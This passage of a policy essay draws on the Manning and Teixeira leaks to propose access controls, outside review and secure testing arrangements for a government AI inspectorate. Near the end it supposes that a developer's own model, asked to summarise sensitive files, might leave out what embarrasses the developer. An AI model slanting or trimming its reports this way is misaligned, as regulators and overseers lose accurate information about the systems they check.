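After 2001 the government shared more information. *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011) reports that the Defense Department's SIPRNet, a classified network that works much like the internet, came to connect about 2,000 locations and 400,000 to 500,000 department users. A search could return documents from any agency that had made them available. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, used that access to copy the documents that WikiLeaks began publishing in 2010.

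Senator Susan Collins asked how Manning could reach diplomatic cables about countries unrelated to the war in Iraq. The answer was that the Defense Department had asked for State Department documents to be available on SIPRNet as a resource for the military (Computerwoche's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened*). Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, admitted that "we took a risk" for the sake of flexibility (Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011)).

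The State Department had posted about 250,000 cables to SIPRNet. In the same period it sent 2.4 million through other systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011), and WikiLeaks didn't get all of the department's cables. The department usually delivers cables automatically to more than 65 agencies, based on the subjects each has requested. The comparison suggests that having many recipients is less dangerous than having one large archive that any of them can search. This is weak evidence, though, because the comparison mostly reflects which network one leaker could use.

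The Pentagon's quickest remedy was to stop most SIPRNet computers from writing to discs and portable drives. By March 2011 about 12 percent could still do so, under controls such as having two people present. Limiting what each person could read was harder. Takai and Ferguson said software could keep a financial analyst away from intelligence, but an intelligence analyst needs enormous amounts of data for the job. Limiting access by job might have kept Manning from the unrelated cables, but probably not from most of the war reports.

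Jack Teixeira had much less reason to see what he read. He maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, a job that gave him access to a top-secret network. He began posting classified information to a Discord chat group as early as February 2022, according to an FBI assessment cited in the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). At first he typed up the contents of documents. Around January 2023 he began posting photographs of them, reportedly because he feared being caught transcribing at work. He was arrested that April and later pleaded guilty.

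Colleagues had noticed him reading intelligence, taking notes on it, and asking suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing. Supervisors twice ordered him to stop. But three people who understood their duty to report him deliberately withheld the full details from security officials, and some unit members feared that those officials might "overreact". Many staff believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything on the network. The unit had encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. At night, a crew of three could print as much as they liked because nobody monitored the printers.

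Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations in wake of Discord leaks* (2023) reported that the Air Force disciplined 15 people, from a staff sergeant to a colonel. A need-to-know rule already existed, and people had caught Teixeira breaking it, but he could still open the files from his account. An AI inspectorate should make its computers enforce the access list, and anyone who sees a violation should report it to a security officer outside the team. Colleagues might be more willing to report violations if the first response is mild, such as suspending access for a day while someone checks.

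### People who can cross a compartment

Even in a well-run compartment, system administrators can often read whatever is on the machines they maintain. The hackers who breached the Comptroller's office used an administrator's privileges to read examiners' email. An inspectorate can encrypt its files so that administrators can move and back them up but not read them. Someone still has to control the keys, and it is safer to require two people to use them together.

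Few civil servants will tell a cabinet secretary that he has no need to know. The 2009 order also lets agencies waive the need-to-know requirement for former presidents, former vice presidents and their former senior appointees, though the appointees may see only items they handled in office. Requiring written requests would make officials think about why they want a file and would leave a record for investigators.

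A lawful order from the president overrides any access list. The 2009 executive order lets an agency send another agency's classified information to a foreign government at the president's direction, without the originating agency's consent. A president can also replace that executive order, which is another reason to leave the most dangerous material at the company.

### Who checks the inspectors?

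A short access list also limits who can notice that a finding is wrong. An inspector might run a weak test and report that a model is safe, or treat a friendly developer more gently than its rival. Officials could then award a contract based on the result, and nobody outside the compartment could compare the two developers' files. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to conceal an error or restrain competition, but only someone who can see the information can tell whether they have done so.

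When need-to-know limits keep outsiders from checking inspectors' work, the usual solution is to have inspectors general review it. They can compare files across companies without publishing them, and they don't report to the inspectors they review. But they may lack the technical knowledge to judge a test, and a president can remove them, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025.

The director of the government's Information Security Oversight Office is also entitled to see special access programs. But an agency can limit access to the director and one employee, or to the director alone if the program is extraordinarily sensitive. One person could check whether an AI compartment has a proper access list but could hardly repeat a complicated test. An agency can also ask the president to let it withhold particular classified information from the office, which doesn't get access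 while the president decides.

Cleared outside engineers could do the technical part. Brundage and colleagues suggest that in the more demanding private audits, an oversight body should get the unredacted report and be able to inspect the audit itself. A government inspectorate could hire reviewers for a few weeks a year to repeat a random sample of its tests on the developers' premises. The sample should include favorable results, because a developer that benefits from a lenient test won't complain about it. The reviewers would add perhaps five people to the need-to-know list, which seems a small risk for a check on work that nobody else can see.

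### Using the companies' own controls

AI companies already restrict access to their models and records, and they could apply many of the same controls to government inspectors. Brundage and colleagues describe companies issuing monitored devices to auditors, which needs no new technology. An official could read training records on a company laptop that blocks copying, with a login that opens only the files for that inspection.

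The drawback of using the company's access controls is that the company would see what the official reads. If an inspector opened three months of one manager's messages, the company could guess what the investigation was about and prepare its answers. It could also learn the questions in a secret test. The company's controls therefore suit material it already holds, while inspectors should keep test questions and interview notes on their own machines. The company could also send its access logs to an inspector general, so that neither side could quietly change them.

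*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists wider access to government personnel vetting among the ways to help AI developers improve security. If that vetting led to clearances, more engineers could read classified findings about their own models and fix the weaknesses.

More ambitious systems would let a tester examine a model without either side revealing its secrets. The test runs inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that hides the model from the tester and the tester's questions from the company. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried this only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

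An American agency inspecting an American company can manage with a locked room and a short list of people with access. Rival governments would need more than that to inspect each other. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data center computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. They would need special hardware and a data center that both sides had checked.

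AI could write some of the summaries. Brundage and colleagues suggest using it to summarize or analyze material too sensitive to share directly, which could give another regulator a quick answer without adding a human reader. But a developer's own model might leave out what embarrasses the developer, and using a rival's model would mean giving it the developer's secrets. An open-weight model running on the inspectorate's own computers would avoid both problems, if someone on the access list checked its summaries against the files.
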